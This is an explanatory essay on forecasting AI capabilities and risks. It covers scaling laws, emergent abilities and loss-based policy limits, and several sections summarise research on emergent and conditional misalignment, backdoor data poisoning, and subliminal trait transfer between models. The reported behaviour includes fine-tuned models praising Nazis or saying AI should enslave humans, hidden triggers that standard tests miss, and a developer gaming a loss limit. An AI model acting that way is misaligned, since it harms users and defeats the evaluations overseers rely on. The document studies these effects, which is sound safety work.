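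Even with tuning, the laws held for only about one order of magnitude in model size. When the researchers extrapolated further from several independent samples of runs, their estimates of e varied widely. This matters when a developer is choosing between designs. In a comparison of two ways to arrange a network's layers, one design stayed ahead if both curves shared the same e, but the other eventually overtook it if each curve had its own. The researchers recommend relying on the comparison only near the sizes they trained. GPT-4's forecast was a much longer extrapolation, but one success doesn't show how often such forecasts would fail.

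### Why loss does not settle accuracy

Researchers often predict a model's performance on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs, by fitting one curve from scale to loss and another from loss to task score. The second step is much less reliable than the first.

Loss depends on both how often a model is right and how confident it is. Suppose two models each choose between two possible next words on ten occasions. The first gives the right word a 60% chance eight times and a 40% chance twice, so its accuracy is 80% and its loss is 0.59. The second gives the right word a 99% chance nine times and a 0.1% chance once. Its accuracy is 90%, but its single confident mistake raises its loss to 0.70. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one.

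Most tasks also depend on a small part of what a model learns, so a model may lower its average loss by predicting recipes and sports reports better without improving at chemistry. Average performance over a large collection of tasks tends to change smoothly, as Hu and colleagues note, while performance on individual tasks may level off or get worse. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability often corresponds to an individual task.

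### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks that require these abilities, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. If a harmful ability emerged this way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

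Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the task. If a task needs 50 correct steps, each step succeeds independently, and no mistake can be repaired, the chance of completing it is the accuracy per step raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 50 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
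| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

If researchers count correct steps, scores rise gradually with scale, but if they give credit only for completing the whole task, the same models' scores barely change and then jump.

Forecasters can make use of this objection by tracking the smoother measure and calculating from it the result they care about. The leap still matters, though. If the 50 steps make up a break-in to a hospital's computers, the hospital cares whether the attacker completes them all. The calculation also requires a very precise forecast. If accuracy per step is forecast to be between 0.97 and 0.99, the chance of completing all 50 steps could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

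Scoring does not explain every jump either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain threshold, even under smooth measures. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work on breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. The measurement objection therefore holds for only some abilities, and a forecaster who has only small models may be unable to tell which ones before the jump happens.

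### How often tasks scale predictably

Lourie and colleagues went back to an earlier study of 46 downstream tasks, including popular tests of reading and common sense, and looked at how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed a smooth curve that could support a forecast. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

- breakthrough scaling, in which scores stay flat and then rise sharply;
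- inverse scaling, in which scores get worse as models improve at predicting text;
- nonmonotonic scaling, in which scores change direction;
- noisy scaling, in which there is a trend but individual models lie far from it;
- trendless scaling.

In inverse scaling, models get worse at a task as they grow. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in a public contest and published them in 2023. One task asks for a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models have memorised the saying better, so they are more likely to give the usual ending despite the instruction. Even a steady decline may not continue. Another task describes a bet and how it happened to turn out, then asks whether making the bet was wise. Models did worse on this task as they grew, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

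The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. The earlier study had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared to be ahead when they measured it on computer code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code. If a C4 model predicts code as well as a RedPajama model does, it has probably learned more about everything else.

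The 39% figure describes one set of experiments and shouldn't be read as the share of all tasks that are predictable. The researchers could compare their results with a second study for ten tasks, and three of those tasks followed different patterns in the two studies. One test of common sense had an irregular curve in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, and a smooth curve in the second. A reading test showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. Better experiments might therefore raise the share. For now, a developer who finds a smooth curve for a task has to check it again after changing the test or the training method.

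### Watching the task as well as the loss

Research published in 2026 has improved forecasts under narrower conditions. If developers keep the training data the same, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues use this regularity, which others had discovered, to compare designs on small models. The design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding abilities, though the developer still doesn't know what those abilities will be. If the data changes, the regularity no longer holds, and small experiments become much less predictive.

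Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of looking for a single formula for all tasks. Its training data were the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu forecasts how accuracy will change over the rest. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future losses. The improvement varied by task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the average error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, it fell only from 6.5 points to 5.3.

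About 90% of the improvement came from using the accuracy the model had already shown and dropping the fixed formula. The remaining 10% came from the losses on individual tokens, which an average hides. NeuNeu also worked on tasks that were not in its training data and on models with up to 12 billion weights, although the largest model in that data had 1 billion. It estimated its own uncertainty fairly well, with 77.6% of results falling inside its 80% prediction ranges. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard curve and 50% for guessing.

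A company could use such forecasts to stop an unpromising run early or to prepare safeguards while a run continues, but not to decide whether to start one, because NeuNeu needs data from part of the run. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks. An agent that writes and runs programs is harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods for agents by testing them on past models. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly from computation or release date. Others first predict a measure of general ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences, and then convert it into a score.

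### What post-training adds

The curves that relate loss to ability all describe models at the end of pre-training. Post-training and lengthy reasoning before answering can both add to a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss.

Suppose a pre-trained model gets each step of the 50-step task right 95% of the time, so it completes the task 8% of the time. If reinforcement learning then teaches it to check its work and it corrects half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and it completes the task 28% of the time. A forecast based on loss would have missed the whole gain.

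For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with about the same loss as GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the same reasoning training, has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

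Trends in ability can therefore change speed while loss barely moves. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research institute's own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove that these caused it. Forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

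Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, deal with this problem by studying the test scores of finished models instead of their loss. They collected the scores of about 7,000 models on six tests and estimated how much computation each model had used in pre-training. They then fitted the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of computation, as a forecast of what a skilled developer could achieve. With 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for example, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

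The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of later models at or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good for planning, but two points is a large error for anyone worried about exceptional models, because it means 4% of models could exceed the curve instead of 2%. The periods after the first were also only three months long. A further check on about 2,400 models released up to March 2026 found that the older curves still held for most tests.

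Mathematics was the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics test. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Pre-trained models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so the method works best where post-training changes little. An improved training method can make an old forecast far too low, and developers may not know about the improvement when they forecast.

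### Loss as a limit on AI development

In November 2026 loss became the subject of a policy debate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards and published the figures for OpenAI's own models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, followed eight days later. It calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The OpenAI essay does not specify a first limit or who would check compliance.

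Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit on AI models. Lorica points out that many benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish new models, while loss has continued to track progress. A limit on loss would also catch pre-training improvements that get more out of the same computation, which a limit on computation would miss. Developers can forecast loss before a large run, so they could know in advance whether a planned model would cross the limit.

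A developer that trained a model to below a given loss could not know beforehand what it would be able to do. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know which capabilities these will be and says that current tests may not cover them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about training below the current loss, so it partly supports a limit, but nobody can work out from loss alone where that limit should be.

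A trend over time can also break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the first line would have seriously underestimated the improvement within months. The scaling law could still hold, because it relates loss to size and data and doesn't predict how fast developers will increase them or improve their methods. According to the post on Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The post's author doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

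Comparisons between companies are harder still. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and for each model the values of −ln p for all the tokens add up to 300. If one model divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0, and the second model would seem much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but not the effect of different training data, which can make one company's model look better on code and another's on conversation.

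Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an incomplete basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. He also argues that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong.

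His third objection is that companies that could not improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

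Kaplan's case against using loss alone is convincing, given the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3. His alternatives more directly measure what people fear, but developers learn most of them only after training the model. Loss is available earlier, and a limit meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built needs some forecast made before training, so loss is worth keeping as one of several measures.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

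Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would leave out its propensities, which are what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. A model that can write a program to steal passwords may refuse, or may write it for anyone who asks. Much of this difference comes from post-training. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to solve problems.

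Suppose a company makes two products from the same pre-trained model. When users ask for help with a crime, one complies 2% of the time and the other 90%. Their pre-training loss is identical, so a forecaster who knows only the loss must give both the same probability of complying. If requests are divided equally between them, the best forecast is 46%, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25, roughly the same as forecasting 50% every time. A forecaster who knows which product is which can expect a score of about 0.05.

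Scale may still affect tendencies. Pachocki expects models with lower loss to recognise more often that they are being tested, but does not forecast how much more often. The task with the altered saying is another example, since a large model can write the unusual last word but tends to write the familiar one. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors. A larger model can also still fail on tasks that people find easy. To forecast what a model will tend to do, developers need to know its size, what they trained it on and how it behaves after training.

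## How training data shapes what can be anticipated

A model gets most of its abilities and habits from its training data, so someone who knows the data should be able to foresee some of the model's failures. For example, developers can count the snowy scenes in a collection of driving videos and expect trouble in snow if there are few. In other cases, the data looks harmless, but the model learns something from it that surprises even its developers.

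### Wrong labels

Many systems learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and developers test them on other labelled examples. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five people reviewed each flagged example. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers agreed with it.

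On average, an estimated 3.3% or more of the labels in each dataset were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. It was nearly 6% in ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition. The true rates are probably higher, because reviewers checked only the examples flagged as possible errors.

Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the two image tests the researchers studied in detail. On the mislabelled examples alone, however, larger models did worse than smaller ones when scored against the corrected labels. People make systematic mistakes, such as labelling a tiger as a cheetah, and a large model can learn these mistakes from the training data and then get credit for repeating them in the test.

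Wrong labels are especially a problem when failures are rare. Suppose 3.3% of a test's labels are wrong, and two systems truly fail on 0.1% and 1% of cases. If neither system's answers match the wrong labels, they will appear to fail on about 3.4% and 4.3% of cases. The second system will appear to fail only about a quarter more often than the first, although it actually fails ten times as often. Developers can foresee this problem and correct it by checking labels. Flagging suspicious examples first often cut the number of examples people had to check by as much as 90%.

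### Rare cases

ISO 26262, the safety standard for software in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can fully specify what each component should do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that machine learning replaces the specification with a training set, which is always incomplete. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for recognising a pedestrian. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a training set that accurately reflects normal traffic may contain very few of them. If a situation occurs in one scene out of 100,000, a random set of 10,000 scenes has about a 90% chance of not including it.

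A test set can have the same gap. The failure rate that users experience depends on how often each situation occurs:

failure rate = Σ (frequency of situation × chance of failure in that situation)

Suppose a car's vision system fails in 0.01% of ordinary scenes and in 10% of scenes with a person lying on the road. If scenes with a person lying on the road make up 0.01% of the test, the measured failure rate is 0.011%. If they make up 1% of scenes near a nightclub, the real failure rate there is ten times as high, at 0.11%. Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can know these frequencies perfectly for a task as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

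Developers can anticipate gaps in training data that they think to look for. Salay and colleagues recommend writing a specification for the training set and measuring how well the data covers it. They also suggest partial rules, such as rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall. For the most safety-critical functions, they doubt that better training data alone can ever make errors rare enough. They suggest running several recognisers trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning. This can reveal a failure that nobody predicted from the data, though not if all the recognisers make the same mistake.

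### Misleading correlations and repeated examples

A model may also learn a pattern that holds in its training data but not where people use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The marks helped it score well on similar images, but they would be missing when it diagnosed a patient no doctor had yet examined. Someone who looked through the training images could have anticipated this, because any accurate model trained on them would be likely to use the marks.

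A test can also mislead if copies of its questions appear in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. If a model has memorised the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 68%, but a forecaster should expect only 60% on new questions. Repetition within the training data can affect behaviour too, as with the famous sayings that larger models have memorised. Developers can search for exact copies before training, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find.

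### Equal scores, different models

Suppose every ambulance in a set of photographs has both a blue light and a red cross. One model could learn to recognise the light and another the cross, and both would do equally well on more photographs of the same kind. The data doesn't determine which pattern a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of data.

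They demonstrated this by training an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The 50 models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

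A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of how well it would handle altered images. The correlations were weak, and the researchers could not rule out that they were zero. The problem persisted in a larger network trained on more data. Across 30 versions of that network, scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

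The researchers also trained ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. For two of the versions, they compared how well the program's confidence matched how often it was right. The two versions were nearly identical in this respect on the four types of camera in the training data but differed clearly on a fifth type. A hospital using the fifth type could not have learned about this difference from the original test.

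Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing a finished model on the new camera or on pixelated images, but they have to think of each condition first. They also have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the model, because the next version may have learned different patterns from the same data.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In other experiments, training a model on one task also changed its behaviour on tasks that seemed unrelated. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw, which the answer did not mention.

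After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a bored user take expired medicines. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning here harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Fine-tuning raised the rate to about 50% in the later GPT-4.1 but had almost no effect on it in weaker models. The questions were chosen to reveal the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users would see it.

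The team also fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. Neither group showed similar misalignment. The researchers therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since inserting flaws is malicious when a programmer does it secretly but not when a user requests them for a class.

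A forecaster who had read all 6,000 training examples would have expected the model to write insecure code, but probably not to praise Nazis. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the first results surprised even researchers. Emergent misalignment has since appeared with several other kinds of data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

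*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing harmless data with harmful data can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. Mixing had seemed to be a remedy because, according to Betley and colleagues, an earlier team found emergent misalignment only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual test questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of code.

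| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who relied on the normal questions would have concluded that the models were almost entirely safe. Some misalignment appeared in the code format even when only 5% of the training mixture was insecure code, and further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully remove it.

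The cue need not look suspicious. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the original control data, in which users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes and which had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on it, but only when the test questions contained similar cues.

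More bad data usually made the models more misaligned on average, but on a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained six models at each of three shares. A smooth average can therefore hide irregular changes on individual questions, as it often does when scale increases.

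Apparent fixes can also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resistant to further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment has held up well in replications, but the evidence that developers can easily prevent or reverse it is much weaker.

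### Traits passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le et al., 2026) found that the student can pick up traits that do not appear in the text. The researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number or simple punctuation and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not change in this way. The researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

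Harmful traits spread too. The researchers made one teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for control students. They also used worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, and filtered out wrong solutions and any that showed signs of misalignment. The rate was then about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

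The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or a closely matched one. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Suppose the student has the teacher's original weights and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this is in the same direction as the teacher's change, one can multiply the two:

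Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student moves at least slightly towards the teacher or, in rare cases, at a right angle to the teacher's change. This is true whether the inputs concern owls or numbers. If the two models had different starting weights, J would be different for each, and matching the teacher's outputs could require a change unrelated to the teacher's. The proof covers a single small step and does not show how strong the effect will be after full training.

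The strength of subliminal learning has been hard to predict in practice. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in two of three models. One student model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. The third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. For some animals the effect was reversed, so a teacher that preferred elephants made its student less likely to choose them. Students trained on one-digit numbers picked up the traits more strongly than those trained on three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less of the hidden signal.

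Inspecting the data did not help either. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### How fragile subliminal learning is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. A setting called the rank controls how complex the change to the model can be. In the paper's experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

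The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standard opening instruction that identified the model as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test included the same instruction, but in 12.9% without it, close to the original 8.9%. The random seed used to generate the numbers also had a large influence, so two datasets from the same teacher could have quite different effects.

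The word "artifact" may be too dismissive, because LoRA is widely used and an effect limited to it would still matter. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that another team also found the effect only with low-rank training but interpreted this as part of the mechanism. Nief and colleagues could not test the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. Still, the results from Nief and colleagues show that a developer would need to know the training method and the prompt, as well as the data, to predict whether a trait will spread.

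Ordinary language can carry traits as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased text while holding a hidden preference for an animal. Students became 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins when the text was unrelated to the animal, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the teacher's preference. A filter that looks for favourable mentions of dolphins would have missed both kinds of text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a finding that traits can pass between models of different designs through natural language, which would make the risk broader than Cloud and colleagues' results with numbers suggest.

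### Poisoned documents and the origin of data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants training documents that teach a model an unwanted behaviour, often a backdoor that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks they tested needed only a small number of documents, and that this number was roughly the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Developers train larger models on more text, and the largest model in the study was trained on about 43 times as much as the smallest, so the poisoned share of its training text was about 43 times smaller.

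A forecaster who tracks only the percentage of bad data would therefore underestimate the risk to large models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes. The finding may not hold for more complicated or more harmful behaviour.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises as the corrupted share of its training data grows. The shape of this curve depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. Such a curve can help a developer predict how much a noisy dataset will worsen average text prediction, but not whether a targeted backdoor will work, because a model with almost normal perplexity could still respond to a trigger.

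Developers can foresee that training on text from the open web exposes a model to poisoning, but testers are unlikely to find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. Subliminal learning is similarly hard to detect, because the data may look normal. Cloud and colleagues therefore argue that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data came from as well as how a model behaves. If a developer knows which model wrote a dataset, it can test that model for harmful traits before using the data. This helps only if the records are complete and the tests can detect the trait, and Dubiński and colleagues' results show that standard tests may not.

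### Choosing data with small models

Some effects of training data are easier to forecast. A developer choosing between collections of pre-training text can train a small model on each, then train a large model on the collection that gave the best results. *DataDecide* (2025) tests this practice with 25 collections and models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. It uses the smaller models to predict which collections will give the largest models the best results on ten tasks.

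The measure of success is decision accuracy, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) defines as the share of pairs of collections that the small models put in the right order. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Models with 150 million weights got about 80% right. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, training each of these takes about 2% of the computation needed for a model with 1 billion weights. Training a separate small model on each of the 25 collections would therefore take a little over half the computation of training one large model.

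Prediction accuracy varied by task. Predicting MMLU results took much less compute than predicting HellaSwag results. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every model size. On many tasks, small models score close to chance, so the differences between them are mostly noise.

The ranking of data recipes can also change when developers tune the large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares 23 recipes on models with 125 million and 1 billion weights. The researchers tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each recipe, as a company would. When they trained the small models at a standard learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, the two rankings differed greatly. A forecast of which data is best therefore has to account for how the developer will train the final model.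 Even an accurate forecast concerns average scores, so it gives little warning of behaviour that appears only in specific situations.

### Predicting harm from a model's activations

Another approach is to use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used them to predict where emergent misalignment would appear. Before fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the harmful training examples and averaged the activations. They then measured the distance between this average and the activations for each of 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another AI model score the fine-tuned model's answers for "evilness".

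Prompts closer to the training data generally produced more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. For the models before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The forecast takes little compute because it requires running the original model but not training a new one.

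The forecast ranks prompts by risk but does not estimate what share of answers will be harmful. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. The AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6.

Still, the main result fits other evidence. Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment when test questions resembled the training data in format. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment varied more with the kind of task, such as tutoring or giving critiques, than with the subject. Li and colleagues also found that training data written as code produced about half as much misalignment as the same content written as advice.

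In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, another way to use activations. They compared a model's activations when it was told to be evil with those when it was told to be kind. The difference gives a direction associated with evil behaviour. Adding this direction to the activations or subtracting it changes how misaligned the model is. A developer could also screen data before training by flagging examples that move the activations in that direction.

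Li and colleagues doubt that a single direction can cover every dataset. They extracted such directions from models that had become misaligned in different ways. For one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A screen built from one kind of harmful data could therefore miss another.

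They also reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they told a model to be evil, its harmful answers did not depend on how close a prompt was to the training data. This shows that fine-tuning does not have the same effect as such an instruction. The result doesn't rule out a persona that appears only in some situations, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

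Screening may also work against subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer of traits in tests without reducing performance on the intended task. It also found subliminal learning in eight new tasks, but the strength of the effect varied widely. When the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all. In the screening experiments so far, researchers planted the trait themselves, whereas a developer may not know which trait to look for.

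### Tracing behaviour back to examples

After a model misbehaves, developers may want to know which training examples were responsible. In principle, the influence of one example is easy to define:

influence = behaviour after training on all the data − behaviour after training on all the data except that example

Here "behaviour" could be the share of misaligned answers. Measuring the influence of each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples exactly would take 6,000 additional training runs. Methods for larger datasets estimate influence from a single trained model by calculating how each example would change the model's weights. This takes much less computation, but the estimates can be poor if the effect of removing one example depends on the others in the data.

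Emergent misalignment is difficult to trace this way. Removing one insecure program would hardly change the result, because the model would still learn the same habit from the other 5,999. Developers would have to test groups of examples, and they would need some idea of which ones belong together.

In one clear success, Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025, as described by Nief and colleagues) traced subliminal learning to the tokens on which the teacher and student models would have made different predictions. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. Finding the tokens this way requires comparing the two models' predictions, so a developer has to know which model wrote the data.

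## Confidence estimates and when to trust them

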